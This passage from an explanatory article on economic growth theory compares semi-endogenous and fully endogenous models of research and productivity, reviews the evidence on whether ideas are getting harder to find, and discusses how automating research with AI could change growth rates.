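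The models also have different implications for research subsidies, which still affect the level of income. In Kortum's numerical examples, production workers earn less than they add to output, so too many people become researchers. He thought this result would probably reverse if discoveries also helped later researchers. Segerstrom found that governments should subsidise research when quality steps are small and tax it when they are large. Li showed that Segerstrom's result depends on how readily consumers switch between products, and that under some conditions a subsidy is always best.

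## Rival explanations and later evidence

Jones's model fits the postwar record, but it implies that policy cannot change long-run growth. In 1998, Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson published models that fit the same record but in which policy can. In their explanation, rich countries multiplied their research without growing faster because a larger economy makes more products, so it needs more researchers to keep improving all of them at the same rate.

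### More products instead of faster progress

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of merchant ships. Gilfillan noticed in 1935 that inventors often solve the same problem in several ways at about the same time. James Watt was especially proud of the linkage that guided his steam engine's piston rod, but in a 1901 book Gilfillan found 20 ways of doing the same job.

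A larger market makes more of these alternatives profitable. Consumers gain from the variety, but each product needs its own researchers to keep improving. Suppose a country has 100 products and 1,000 researchers working on each. If its population and number of products both double, it needs 200,000 researchers instead of 100,000 to improve every product as quickly as before.

Young objected that Jones had removed the scale effect only by also removing long-run growth. This objection holds only when the population is constant.

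Economists call the 1998 models fully endogenous because in most of them policy can change long-run growth. If a government raises the share of people in research, each product gets more researchers and improves faster permanently. In Young's example, however, a proportional subsidy to innovation adds new products until each gets only as much research as before, so it increases variety but leaves long-run growth unchanged.

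### Two parameters that must equal 1

In *Growth*, his 1998 review of these models, Jones wrote them in a common form. Let the number of products be B = L^β, where L is the population. If β (beta) is 1, the number of products doubles when the population does. The sL researchers divide equally among the products, and each product follows the first-generation research equation, so its stock of ideas grows at the rate

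g_A = δsL/B = δsL^(1−β)

Consumers also benefit from variety itself. If θ (theta), a number above 1, measures how much they value it, income per person grows at

g = (θ−1)βn + σδsL^(1−β)

(Jones's December 1998 version has θ in place of θ−1, because it overlooks that production workers also spread over more products. His argument is the same either way.)

When β is 1, L drops out of the last term, so a larger population no longer raises the growth rate. A larger research share s still does, and growth continues even if the population is constant. If β is below 1, the number of products grows more slowly than the population, so each product gets more and more researchers and the strong scale effect returns. If β is above 1, the number of researchers per product keeps falling, so growth within each product fades. Only the gain from variety remains, and it is proportional to population growth.

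The models also need φ to equal 1 within each product. If φ is lower and β is 1, growth within products again fades to zero. If both are below 1 and there is no duplication of research, the stock of ideas grows in the long run at

g_A = (1−β)n/(1−φ)

This is again semi-endogenous growth, but slower than in Jones's own model. Jones added that the phrase "growth without scale effects", which appears in three of the papers' titles, is misleading because a larger population still raises the level of income in all of these models.

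How much this weakens the fully endogenous models depends on how far the true values of φ and β are from 1. Suppose each product improves by 2% a year at first and the population grows by 1% a year. With φ at 1 and β at 0.9, the rate of improvement takes about 700 years to double, but with β at 0.5 it takes about 140. If β is 1, the rate takes 500 years to halve when φ is 0.9 and 100 when φ is 0.5. So if both parameters are close to 1, the fully endogenous models are good enough for any practical purpose. Jones accepted this and said that only estimates of the parameters could decide between the theories.

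Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, defended both values. They argued that research becomes more complex as technology advances, but that researchers also get more equipment and become more efficient, as factory workers do. In their account, these gains offset the added complexity on a balanced growth path, which would make φ equal to 1. As for β, they argued that a larger population contains more people who might enter an industry with a new product.

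They also saw fixing the parameters in advance as a strength. A theory that sets φ = 1 and β = 1 is simpler and easier to refute than one that allows any φ below 1, since defenders of the looser theory can explain away an awkward finding by choosing another value. This is a good reason to test the stricter theory first, but it does not explain why the number of products should grow exactly in step with the population.

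### A slowdown that had not appeared

In semi-endogenous theory, constant productivity growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing at a constant rate, whereas in fully endogenous theory it requires only that research keep a constant share of the economy's resources.

Ha and Howitt compared these conditions with US data for 1950–2000. The number of researchers in the five largest rich economies kept rising, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds. US productivity growth averaged 1.4% a year and had no significant trend. R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of US GDP every year from 1957 to 2000. These figures met the fully endogenous condition but not the semi-endogenous one.

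Ha and Howitt then tested whether research and productivity move together in the long run. Two series that both drift upwards are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them keeps returning to the same level. Semi-endogenous theory implies that the logarithms of research input and productivity are cointegrated, but they found no sign of this with any of their three measures of research. Fully endogenous theory implies that research relative to the size of the economy keeps returning to the same level, and their test supported this for all seven measures they tried.

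The evidence is weaker than these results suggest. Fifty annual observations are few for detecting a long-run relationship, so a test may easily miss one that exists. Five of the seven measures of relative research also had a significant upward trend, which should have raised growth if the fully endogenous models are right. When Ha and Howitt estimated β rather than fixing its value, seven of their nine estimates were about 1.5 or higher. The same estimates put φ above 1, though imprecisely, and taken at face value these numbers fit neither theory.

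Their forecasts gave a clearer result. They estimated each model on data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then used it to predict productivity up to 2000, given the countries' actual research. Over twelve forecasts, the semi-endogenous model's average error was almost twice its rival's. The semi-endogenous model kept predicting a slowdown because the number of researchers was growing more slowly, but productivity growth rose in the last quarter of the century. Neither model, however, fitted past data much better than a straight line did.

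Military and space research complicates the comparison, since it made up more than half of American R&D in some years. Without it, R&D rises steadily as a share of GDP and the growth rate of the number of researchers no longer falls significantly. These trends favour semi-endogenous theory, but the cointegration tests and forecasts still support the rival theory. Ha and Howitt wanted to keep this research in the data because much of modern computing and aeronautics came out of it. Jones noted that it is usually left out because official statistics value the output of defence and space programmes at cost and so record no productivity growth there.

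Ha and Howitt conceded that none of their tests was decisive, and TFP growth did slow after their data ended. Jones dated the slowdown to about 2003. In the official figures, US TFP growth in 2007–19 was about half its rate in 2000–07. The financial crisis of 2008 may account for part of the fall, so the slowdown does not prove that slower growth in research was the cause, but it does weaken the argument from the forecasts.

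### Steady growth as a long transition

In 2002, Jones explained how growth could stay steady for decades under semi-endogenous theory even if the long-run rate is much lower. A single rise in the share of people in research lifts growth only temporarily. If the share keeps rising, however, new boosts replace the fading ones, and growth can stay constant at a rate above its long-run level. Jones called this a constant growth path, which, unlike a balanced growth path, cannot last forever.

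He estimated what had driven US growth between 1950 and 1993, when output per hour rose by 2% a year:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.63 | 32% |
| Rising share of workers in research, five countries | 0.97 | 49% |
| Growing labour force, five countries | 0.32 | 16% |
| More capital relative to output, and other changes | 0.08 | 3% |

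Jones calculated the education figure from a rise of about four years in average schooling, with each year making workers about 7% more productive. For the research figure, he counted scientists and engineers in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, assuming that the five countries share ideas. The share of these countries' workers in research more than quadrupled but was still below 1% in 1993. Only the contribution of the growing labour force could last indefinitely.

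The calculation assumes that the theory is correct. Jones assumed that a 1% increase in research raises productivity by 0.27% in the long run, a value he chose so that the contributions would add up to actual growth. He also used average growth rates over the whole period, so he did not address Ha and Howitt's finding that growth in the number of researchers had slowed. If the number of researchers grows more slowly, productivity growth should eventually slow too.

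The delay depends on how much research is duplicated. With Jones's figure of 0.27 and no duplication, productivity growth would close half the gap to its new rate in about 13 years, which is too fast to fit the steady growth of the late twentieth century. If λ is 0.25, so that extra researchers add much less to discovery at any one time, closing half the gap would take about 50 years. Ha and Howitt objected that lags this long would make the theory's long-run predictions untestable with the available data and of little use for policy.

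In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones made a rougher calculation for income per person since 1950, which had also grown by about 2% a year. He attributed 0.5 percentage points to education, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.7 to the rising share of researchers, and 0.3 to better use of talent and other resources, largely because women and Black Americans faced fewer barriers to skilled work. Population growth contributed the remaining 0.3, so growth would fall to 0.3% a year if the other factors leveled off, as schooling among young Americans largely has.

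### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Both theories imply that, for the economy as a whole, each researcher contributes less to percentage growth than before, but they differ about individual products. In the fully endogenous models, φ is 1 within each product, so a product should improve faster when more people work on it.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity as the growth rate of output or performance divided by the number of researchers. Since the early 1970s, the density of computer chips has doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. By the end of their data, maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so research productivity had halved about every ten years. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that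 research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year.

The chip case is strong evidence against φ = 1 within a product, because the extra researchers were working on the same technology. A defender of the fully endogenous models could reply that chips for phones, cars and data centres are now different products, but the growth in the number of products would have to account for almost all of the eighteenfold increase in researchers.

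Research productivity can fall because researchers find fewer ideas or because each idea adds less to growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, examined the two separately, using patents to measure ideas. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the familiar pattern, in which R&D spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

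Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The ratio fell among companies listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on, but those companies account for a shrinking share of patents. Innovation has also moved away from manufacturing, whose share of patents fell from over 70% in the late 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. Patents also became more responsive to R&D spending. A firm that raised its R&D by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more in the 2010s.

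The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. In 1977–82, firms whose patent stock grew ten percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew about 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. But the part of growth that is common to all patenting firms, and that their own patents do not explain, declined after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggested that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies are better at keeping rivals from using them.

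These are correlations, and one result supports the opposite conclusion. When Fort and colleagues held each firm's R&D spending constant, the average number of patents declined over time, though they found no such decline with most other measures of research and patent quality. The fall in common growth could also reflect a form of diminishing returns, if firms benefit less from each other's ideas because the new ideas are narrower.

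A rise in patents per dollar would not contradict Jones's equation if each patent represented one new idea and φ were between 0 and 1. The finding is harder to reconcile with the models of Kortum and Segerstrom, in which patents per researcher have to fall.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an idea. TFP growth captures the effect of ideas on output, including ideas that nobody patents, but it also changes with booms, slumps and how an economy uses its resources. Chip density directly measures technical performance, but only for one technology. Patents come closer to counting inventions, but they leave out trade secrets and differ greatly in value. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Both rose relative to R&D, although breakthroughs surged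 during the computer and internet boom and then fell back.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attributed falling research productivity to a change in who does research, rather than to ideas becoming harder to find. They argued that as research expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it, so the average researcher produces less. In their account, the decline ends once the research workforce stops expanding in this way.

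### When machines do research

If machines can do research, its growth no longer depends on the number of people. Suppose the population is constant and a country spends a fixed share of its output on research machines, whose price does not change. Research effort then grows in proportion to output per worker, which is proportional to A^σ. The idea production function becomes

Ȧ ∝ (A^σ)^λ A^φ = A^(φ+λσ)

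Growth accelerates if φ+λσ exceeds 1 and slows if the sum is below 1. If λ and σ are both 1, growth starts at 2% a year and φ is 0.5, growth reaches 4% after 50 years, and the equation gives infinite income after 100. If φ is −1 instead, the same number of ideas arrives every year, and growth falls to 1% after 50 years. The postwar trends in research and productivity imply that growth will slow, but falling computing costs could make research effort grow much faster than output.

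Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks artificial intelligence may well speed up growth, but that "weak links" will delay this. Weak links are essential tasks that hold back production however well machines do the rest, and Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, simulated an economy that automates both production and research. In their simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, but explodes around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

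In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disputes Jones's timing, expecting automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.
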